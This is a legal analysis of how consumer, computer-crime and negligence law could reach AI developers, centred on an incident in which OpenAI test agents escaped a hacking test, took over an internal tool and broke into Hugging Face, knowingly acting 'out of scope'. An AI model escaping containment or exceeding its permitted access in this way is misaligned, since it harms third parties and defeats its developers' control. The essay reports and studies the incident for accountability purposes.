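Four features of the Clean Air Act made the 2007 case possible. Its definition was broad enough to cover a new danger. The word "shall" meant that the agency could not treat regulation as optional. The duty to regulate depended on a factual finding, and since 1977 the wording has let the agency act on a danger it can reasonably anticipate, before the harm is certain. Finally, the right to petition the agency led, after years of inaction, to a formal refusal that a court could review.

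The last feature is the easiest to find, because federal administrative law lets any interested person petition an agency for a rule. Courts review an agency's refusal of a petition, though very deferentially. They normally will not review its decision not to take enforcement action against a particular company, so a claimant is more likely to get judicial review by petitioning for a general rule than by demanding a case against one developer.

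The other features seldom occur together in the statutes that might apply to AI.

| Statute | Words that might cover AI | Model development or only a use? | Must the regulator act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | "Unfair" practices in or affecting commerce | Probably both | General duty to prevent them, but it chooses its cases and rules |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | An "article" made for consumers | Only consumer products | No, it may set standards |
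| Defense Production Act | Information needed to administer the Act | Development, through reporting | No, the President may demand it |
| Federal Power Act | Grid cybersecurity and supply emergencies | Only the power system | No, it may issue orders |
| Federal aviation law | Design and performance of aircraft and equipment | Only use in aviation | Yes, it must set minimum safety standards |
| Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act (finance) | Threats to the security of customer records | Only financial firms' safeguards | Yes, it must set standards |

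The regulators that are required to act supervise the firms that might use AI or suffer an attack, but the statutes that cover a developer's own work let officials decide whether to act.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most promising statute, which bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before a disaster, and the victims need not be the defendant's own customers. A household that lost power in the power-outage example could hardly have avoided the harm, since it may never have heard of the developer. The FTC could also cite its data-security cases, such as *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that weak protection against hackers can be an unfair practice,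 even though the ban dates from 1938, before computer networks existed.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), however, another appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it was too vague to enforce. An order about AI tests would therefore have to name particular precautions. Forcing the Commission to write a rule would be even harder for a petitioner. The Commission may write one only if it has reason to believe that the unfair practice is prevalent, and even then no mandatory language like section 202's "shall" requires it to finish the rule.

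The Defense Production Act is the only statute here that a President has applied to frontier development itself. In October 2023, President Biden relied on it in an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and nothing in the Act obliged him to keep the reporting duty. A petitioner could not have stopped the change with the argument that worked in 2007, because no finding under the Act forces a President to act, and the courts do not treat the President as an agency.

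The Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate an AI toy or household robot that injures people. It would struggle to regulate an unreleased research model, which is not clearly an "article" under the Consumer Product Safety Act and is not made for consumers. The Act's strongest requirement applies to companies, which must report products that pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

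Electricity law comes closer to the power-outage example, but it doesn't regulate the AI developer that would cause the outage. Federal regulators can order new cybersecurity standards only for firms that own, operate or use the main grid. The Energy Secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, which would help after an outage but not prevent one. Courts are also reading that emergency power narrowly. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) describes a ruling that cancelled an order to keep a Michigan coal plant open, because Congress had meant the power for immediate emergencies and not for long-term planning. Judges who read the statute this narrowly are unlikely to extend it to AI laboratories.

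Aviation and finance statutes require regulators to act. The Federal Aviation Administration must set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their equipment, including any AI that a manufacturer installs. Financial regulators must set standards to protect customer records against anticipated threats, and AI agents that break into computer systems are now easy to anticipate. Petitioners could ask financial regulators to update those standards for banks. The updated standards would reduce the damage from an escaped agent but would not make its developer more careful.

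### What the FTC has done

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official said the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) explains that the Commission's earlier inquiry, in 2024, dealt instead with cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers and their effect on competition.

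Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm if the tests result in hacks.

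With these demands, the Commission is treating conduct during testing as a possible consumer-protection matter, which supports the broad reading of the Act but does not establish it. The Commission had announced no violation when it confirmed the inquiry, and no court has decided whether careless testing of an unreleased model is an unfair practice. A first case would be more likely to produce an order than a large fine, because the Commission can usually seek civil penalties only from companies that have broken an existing rule or order. The documents may be more valuable than an order or a fine, because they could confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack.

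### Old words or a new statute

The best argument for using old statutes is that Congress wrote them in general terms because it could not list every future danger. An agency that waits for an AI-specific law may still be waiting after developers have released several more generations of models. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, according to a count cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), and few became law.

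Opponents can cite the same bills to argue that an agency should not use a phrase from 1938 to settle a question Congress has considered so often without settling. This argument failed in 2007 but has been stronger since *West Virginia*. It also has a democratic basis. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his 2007 dissent that grievances such as climate change were for Congress and the President to address, and a decision to slow or license frontier AI would affect national security and a large part of the economy.

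Dickinson thinks general rules against fraud and harm can deal with AI, but he wants courts rather than regulators to apply them, case by case, because large technology companies can capture regulators and agencies struggle to update their rules. The slow history of the vehicle standards supports his complaint about agencies. But relying on courts works less well for catastrophes, because a regulator can require a precaution before anyone has suffered a loss.

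How much a petition asks for probably matters more than how old the statute is. A petition could ask the FTC for a rule on how developers contain agents during hacking tests. Such a rule would address a documented problem and resemble the agency's data-security work, and it would leave Congress to decide whether anyone may train the next model. Even a successful petition would have a drawback, because federal regulation can block some tort claims. The main American oil lobby did not campaign to abolish the endangerment finding, partly because, experts told Nilsen, the industry feared that a patchwork of state laws and a wave of nuisance suits would take its place.

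## Using computer-crime and consumer statutes against AI developers

A petitioner may wait years for a regulator to act, but some statutes let victims, nonprofits or state attorneys general go straight to court. Claimants have begun to use two kinds of these statutes against AI developers. Computer-crime statutes let the owner of a hacked machine sue the intruder, and consumer statutes let states and some private claimants challenge unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators wrote these statutes with human hackers and dishonest sellers in mind, so a claimant has to show that someone had the required mental state when an AI agent broke into a computer without being told to, or that a company gave false reassurances even though it regularly warns about AI.

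### Two hacking statutes

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1984 and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) from 1987. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue.

| Element | CFAA | CDAFA | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Accessing a computer | Accessing a computer or causing the access | Agents entered from a test that OpenAI ran |
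| Permission | None, or access beyond what the owner allowed | None | None |
| State of mind | Intentional access | Knowing access | Disputed |
| Loss | Usually at least $5,000 in a year | No minimum | About two weeks of a security team's work |
| Who may sue | Anyone who suffers damage or loss | Owner or lessee of the computer or data | Hugging Face, which has not sued |

It can be unclear whether an AI agent has permission to visit a website that is open to customers, whereas permission is seldom in doubt after a break-in. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a site's owner can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Amazon warned the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site, but lost its injunction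 because it could not show that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) is the first from a federal appeals court on AI agents and hacking law. Perplexity's browser runs on the customer's own machine. When the customer asks the agent to shop, the browser sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The Ninth Circuit held on 4 August that the customer was accessing Amazon with the agent's help, and that the agent was a tool and could not itself be the person the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers to. The claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason, because even that broader statute applies to "the person accessing or causing the access", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI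 Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Hugging Face facts are better for a claimant. There was no customer, and OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). If the agents were tools, OpenAI is the only person who could have been using them. OpenAI could reply that Perplexity's customers chose the website, but nobody chose Hugging Face, so no person accessed it in the statutory sense. That would be a strange result for an anti-hacking law, but courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, even in civil suits, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this rule. OpenAI's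 reply is weaker under California law because CDAFA refers to causing access, and California courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to run their agents on customers' machines. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. If a developer followed this advice, victims might have a hacking claim only against the customer, who probably could not pay for a catastrophe. But the court limited its decision to access under these statutes and left tort claims open.

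Loss is easy to prove if the victim had to investigate. In the Amazon case, the trial judge counted as loss the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block the agent, and the appeal court did not fault this reasoning. Two weeks of work by Hugging Face's security team would far exceed the $5,000 threshold.

In the power-outage example, the electricity company could sue under either statute. The idle factories and shops would have no claim under CDAFA because they neither own nor lease the hacked computers. The CFAA is more promising for them because anyone who suffers loss from a violation can sue, and its definition of loss includes revenue lost when service is interrupted. On a generous reading, this could cover part of the $26 billion that often can't be recovered in negligence. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court said that the definition focuses on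 technological harm to computers and data, and a shop that loses power has usually suffered no such harm. The Act also forbids civil claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer would argue that this bars claims over a badly contained agent.

### What a company knows about its agents

Under California's Penal Code, defendants act "knowingly" if they know the facts that make their conduct a crime, even if they don't know that it is illegal. A claimant would therefore have to show that OpenAI knew its agents were entering, or would enter, other people's computers.

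Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says intent is easy to establish when a user tells an agent to hack and very hard to establish when the agent does something nobody could have anticipated. A broad instruction to a highly capable agent is a difficult case between these two. The Hugging Face incident falls somewhere between that middle case and the hardest one, because OpenAI told its agents to exploit software flaws but meant them to do so inside a closed test. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion, according to law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

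One way to fill the gap is to treat the agents like employees. A company is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even if they disobey orders, and courts often treat what employees know as the company's knowledge. The agents' written reasoning would then be very damaging evidence against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that one agent's reasoning described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", and that other agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

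In law, however, an agent must be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's agent as a tool fits that view. Classifying the agents as tools therefore helps to attribute the access to OpenAI but makes it harder to attribute the agents' apparent knowledge to the company. Calling OpenAI an accomplice does not solve the problem either, because an accomplice must deliberately take part in the crime, as Just Security explains.

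Another theory focuses on how the company ran the test. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a CFAA provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off the safeguards of a model built to find software flaws, then leaving it with a route to the internet, could be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers, and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote software update damaged car systems.

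This theory has a serious gap because that provision requires the access to be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. Each was mistaken only about what would happen next. OpenAI says it built its test to keep the agents in, which would make the entry itself an accident. A neighbouring provision of the CFAA does not require even recklessness about the damage, so showing recklessness does little for a claimant who cannot prove intentional access.

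President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers "illegally", but the Act still determines whether the access is illegal, so the order does not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence to a charge of recklessness. However, the same record could hurt a company if its analysis predicted the break-in.

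The most promising theory relies on what the company's staff knew. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. To establish it, the Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's chronology, which is based on the complaint, agents reached the internet by 26 May and seized administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took that tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later.

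These dates would be strong evidence of carelessness. They prove knowledge only if staff understood by 7 July that agents were likely to break into someone else's systems, and internal messages from that week would be better evidence of that than anything now public. OpenAI can reply that reaching the internet is different from hacking a company, and *Global-Tech* expressly held that recklessness is not enough. That reply would be less convincing from a developer that repeats a similar test with similar barriers after July 2026, because it would struggle to claim that it had not considered the possibility of a break-in.

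Even so, hacking law is poorly suited to rare disasters. The developer in the power-outage example faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage each year. Smaller intrusions were presumably more likely, but the developer was not wilfully blind if it thought any break-in improbable. A company can be liable in negligence for ignoring a small chance of an enormous loss, but usually not under a statute that requires knowledge.

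### What AB 316 removes

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

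The statute removes a defence but does not create a claim. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The Senate's amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these remaining defences, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A developer could still argue that a user's instructions caused the damage, or that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The second argument may use much of the same evidence as the barred defence that the agent acted independently. A judge would have to let the developer show that the behaviour was unforeseeable but stop it from arguing that the agent's independence alone excuses the developer.

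AB 316 does not mention intent, and it probably still allows a company to argue that it did not know what its agent was doing. Knowledge is something the claimant has to prove, so a company that denies it is not offering the agent's autonomy as an excuse. A claimant might respond that the list of permitted defences leaves out intent, so a company may not use its agent's independence to deny knowledge. But the legislature could have declared that a developer is taken to know what its agents do, and it did not. AB 316 is also a state law, so it does not change the CFAA's requirement of intentional access.

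AB 316 therefore adds most to claims that do not depend on the developer's knowledge, such as negligence. The developer in the power-outage example could not blame the agent, so the court would turn directly to whether the developer should have taken the $20 million precaution.

### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the complaint against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing the access, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. It cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

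LASST does not claim to be a victim of the hack. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it showed no intention of suing, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). He told WIRED he thought there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Whatever those reasons are, companies hacked by AI agents will often do business with AI developers or their suppliers, so the victims with the best claims may be reluctant to sue.

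Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under CDAFA. LASST avoids this limit by using the ban on "unlawful" practices in California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Courts let a claimant borrow almost any other law to show that a practice is unlawful, even a criminal statute that the claimant could not enforce directly. LASST must still prove every element of the borrowed law, including that OpenAI acted knowingly.

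The law is flexible, but it offers limited remedies and has a strict rule about who can sue. A private claimant can get an injunction or recover money that the defendant took from it, but not damages. Since 2004, when voters tightened the law, the claimant must also have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings.

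The leading case on this kind of loss is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, said it had diverted at least 200 hours of staff time to oppose an insurer's restrictions on referrals. California's Supreme Court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if an organisation spends it responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

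LASST's hours fit the first part of this test fairly well, since its mission is to make AI and other technologies safer. The second part may be harder to meet because LASST is a legal organisation. Its research for a briefing on the hack could easily also serve as research for the complaint, so its time records will matter. Suing in state court helps, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for standing in federal court. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California filed its own suit over the hack in November. That suit avoids the issue because a public prosecutor can use the UCL without showing any loss.

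AB 316 may also fit LASST's case less well than LASST assumes in its complaint. It applies to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. LASST can answer that the hack caused its staff to lose time, but a court could easily think the legislature meant a more direct harm.

LASST asks for attorneys' fees and an order that forbids OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers without authorization, either itself or through its agents. This order would add little, because it mostly repeats CDAFA, and after the next escape the parties would again argue about whether OpenAI had acted knowingly. An order to run hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, or to stop a test when an agent gets out, would be easier to enforce and would improve safety more. A judge may also prefer it, because courts are reluctant to order a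 defendant simply to obey the law.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the hack "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any of the claims yet.

### The states' deception suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to the National Law Review, the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. The motion cites the Hugging Face hack and other incidents involving the software site Ruby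 Gems and an Australian government website.

Florida's request about advertising is a natural remedy for deception. Its request about development is much harder to justify on that basis, because a false claim about ChatGPT did not cause an unreleased model to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI could comply with an order against misleading advertising and still run the same tests. To stop them, Florida needs a legal claim under which the testing itself is unlawful.

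Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of their attorneys general are Republicans and one is a Democrat. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately in their own courts but share counsel, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints give examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide, violence and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

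Little of the eight states' litigation against OpenAI concerns catastrophic harm. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents, and Arkansas wants to restrict advanced testing and self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The states also seek penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who came to harm. OpenAI has defended its safety measures, which include parental controls and reminders to take breaks. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

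### Warnings and reassurances

These cases are structured much like the climate deception suits. Climate claimants contrast Exxon's internal research with its public statements of doubt, as the states do with what they say OpenAI knew and its promises of safety. Bernard and Hendrix describe the alleged "façade of safety", which includes the company's largely abandoned nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also rely on whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that the states allege the company "knowingly misled" the public.

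But the broadest deception theory, that the industry hid how dangerous advanced AI could be, is much weaker than the equivalent claim against oil companies in climate cases. AI companies have publicly warned of the danger. In 2023 Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It is hard to persuade a judge that such a company concealed the possibility of catastrophe.

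However, a developer's general warnings about AI do not excuse its specific reassurances. A parent who has heard that some future AI might end civilisation has learned nothing about whether today's chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old, so the states' claims about children are stronger than any claim about extinction. A deception claim about catastrophic risk would need an equally specific statement, such as a developer's assurance that it had isolated its tests from the internet or applied certain safeguards to every model.

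In securities cases, courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet in late May, nearly two months before the company told the public about the Hugging Face hack. If OpenAI said during that time that agents might one day escape a test, a claimant could cite the securities cases by analogy. This is the closest parallel to the Exxon documents, though it covers weeks rather than decades.

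The warnings harm developers most outside deception law, because they make a disaster easier to call foreseeable. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November cite the "catastrophic" events that the companies' own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit against OpenAI, she quoted Altman's recent remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied, "we refuse to accept that" (HPPR, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). The remark is a weak basis for a deception claim because it was candid, but a jury deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough might hold it against the company.

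## Proving that a developer was negligent

A claimant suing for negligence does not have to show that the developer knew what its agent was doing, which is the hardest question in hacking law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now, and he defends it against scholars who would replace it with a stricter standard. The claimant still has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and took too little care.

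### To whom a developer owes care

The general duty of care covers physical harm, so the developer of an escaped agent owes that duty to the people the agent injures, unless the developer persuades the judge to make an exception. The duty applies even if the developer never sold the model. As Ramakrishnan points out, it covers a model that a company uses only internally, one that thieves copy from the company's servers, and one that the company lends to an outside tester without checking the tester's security.

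Judges do make exceptions to the duty of care after very large accidents. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on his building's dark basement stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the electricity company owed him no duty, although a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent. His landlord was the customer for the lighting on the stairs, and the judges feared that extending the duty beyond customers would make the company liable to millions of people. The developer in the power-outage example would cite *Strauss* to avoid paying for some of the injuries. But it has no contract with any of the victims, so limiting its duty to people with a contract would excuse it completely. Its agent also attacked the grid, whereas the company in *Strauss* had failed to maintain a service.

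For pure economic loss, by contrast, there is normally no duty unless the claimant can show a special reason for one, such as a close relationship with the defendant. This rule can divide the losses from a single accident, as it did in the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972). Workmen cut the cable to a steel factory, which lost power for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered for the damaged metal in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the four more melts it would have made while the power was off.

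American courts mostly do not allow negligence claims for financial loss alone. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship could not recover for the time it lost. In 2019, California's Supreme Court likewise denied recovery to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The usual justification is that financial loss spreads from an accident with no obvious place to stop. New Jersey allows such claims, but only from a small, identifiable group that the defendant had particular reason to foresee, which would not include everyone who uses electricity in a region. Most of the $26 billion in the power-outage example therefore could not be recovered in negligence.

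The rule could even defeat a claim by Hugging Face, whose main known loss was its staff's time. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a computer system's owner had no tort claim over unwanted emails that neither damaged the system nor impaired its working, even though the owner's staff had spent time trying to block them. Ramakrishnan discusses a nearly identical hypothetical in which a model repeatedly enters a database and the owner has to pay to investigate, and he concludes that the owner currently has no remedy in tort. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because credentials were stolen and data was copied. Still, the best-documented escape of an AI agent so far may have caused no loss that ordinary negligence law compensates.

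### Whether the precaution was worth its cost

The standard way to think about breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving the barge unattended was negligent if keeping someone aboard would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If a precaution would only reduce the risk, its cost should be compared with the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss.

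In the power-outage example, the precaution costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of the outage from 0.001 to 0.0002, a reduction of 0.0008. If the whole $30 billion loss counts, that reduction is worth $24 million a year (0.0008 × $30 billion), so the developer was negligent. If only the $4 billion of physical harm counts, it is worth $3.2 million a year, and a careful developer could have skipped the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost only if at least $25 billion of the loss counts.

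Opinions differ on which losses count. On the narrow view, a developer can only be careless towards particular people. If it owes an idle shop no duty of care, the shop's lost sales cannot help show that it was negligent towards an injured hospital patient. On the wider view, courts restrict claims for financial loss to keep liability manageable, even though the losses are real, so a careful company should consider all of them when it decides how to run a test. The wider view seems to better describe what careful people do. But the claimant could still lose under it, because some of the $26 billion only moves from one business to another, as when a shopper buys tomorrow or in the next town. If such transfers exceed $5 billion, the precaution again costs more than it saves.

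A claimant on the narrow view can also argue that all the harm containment prevents should count, because containment that stops an agent from reaching the grid also stops it from reaching hospitals and water systems. To justify the $20 million, containment would have to prevent another $16.8 million a year in death, injury and property damage.

Proving breach would not by itself change the developer's incentives much. If a court counts the whole $30 billion in deciding what care requires but awards damages only for the $4 billion, a developer that skips the precaution faces an average of $4 million a year in damages. A developer interested only in money would still skip it to save the $20 million.

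All of this assumes that someone knows the probabilities. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no AI agent has yet caused a regional blackout, and nobody could distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-5,000 risk by watching for a few years. In the table, the precaution always removes four fifths of the risk, and only the starting probability varies.

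| Yearly chance of an outage without the precaution | Value of the precaution if all $30 billion counts | Value if only the $4 billion counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $240 million | $32 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example) | $24 million | $3.2 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $12 million | $1.6 million |

Even with the whole loss included, the claim fails if the true probability is below about 1 in 1,200. Expert witnesses could easily disagree about whether the probability is that high, and the claimant has the burden of proof. Her best evidence would probably be smaller incidents. If she can prove how often agents escape from tests, the experts have to guess only what share of those escapes would end in disaster.

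Jurors seldom see such calculations. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Plaintiffs may even use a company's calculation as evidence against it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because of evidence that managers had weighed the cost of a safer design against deaths and injuries.

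### Custom, company policy and safety statutes

In practice, lawyers more often prove breach by comparing the defendant's conduct with an existing standard, such as industry custom. Falling short of custom is strong evidence of negligence, but following it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Radio would have warned the crews, but hardly any tug owners supplied radio sets. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

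This matters for frontier AI because so few companies develop it that they could set a low standard for one another. OpenAI responded to California that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. That is a weak defence based on custom. The claimant may not need to show an industry-wide practice, because if one competitor already runs its hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, the precaution is clearly practicable.

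A developer's own safety policy is useful evidence for the same reason, but it doesn't set the legal standard. Courts worry that companies would write weaker policies if every departure from a strict one counted as negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer sued in New York would therefore argue that its policy voluntarily went beyond reasonable care, while the claimant would argue that the policy required only reasonable care.

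OpenAI's admission that its tests lacked some of the safeguards on its public models supports this argument, because the safeguards existed and OpenAI's later experiment suggests that they could have helped. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure a model's hacking ability while safeguards are blocking it. That would be a fair answer about the model's refusals, but not about containing the test environment or having someone monitor the alarms.

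Violating a safety statute doesn't always help prove that a developer was negligent. In California, a court presumes negligence from a violation only if the violation caused the harm. A developer that fails to file a required report has broken the law, but that failure rarely causes an AI agent to escape. Complying with a statute doesn't clear the developer either, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

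None of these comparisons requires anyone to explain what happened inside the model, just as nobody needs neuroscience to decide that a driver was careless. Courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, which is Ramakrishnan's reply to scholars who think that the opacity of neural networks will defeat negligence claims.

### When the only precaution is not to build

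In every example so far, the developer could have taken a precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, thinks that this may not be true of the worst AI accidents. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures will come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A court looks for a specific step that the defendant should have taken, and in such a case the only step available would be not to build or release the system. Courts rarely treat the decision to go ahead as the breach, just as they don't ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

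Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a serious danger that nobody can control is a careless way to develop AI. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Although people accept the ordinary risks of driving, he adds, they have never accepted that a company may release a dangerous system because nobody understands its dangers. He says a developer that made this argument to a jury would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence, as each said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions.

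Ramakrishnan is probably right about juries, and about products whose dangers are already apparent. The authorities he cites give his argument less support when the risk is remote. He quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. But the claimant, who was hit by a ball in the road outside the ground, lost because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years and the risk was too small. The American *Restatement* that Ramakrishnan relies on for the general duty of care also suggests that judges may rule out claims that merely making a product was negligent. And the AI defendants he surveyed faced claims about harmful chatbots, where possible safeguards were easy to name.

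In the power-outage example, the outage could still have happened after the developer took the $20 million precaution. The remaining risk was 1 in 5,000 a year, an average annual loss of $6 million even with all $30 billion of harm counted. Any successful laboratory could show that its work was worth more than that, so even a court willing to consider whether the developer should have built the agent at all would find for the developer.

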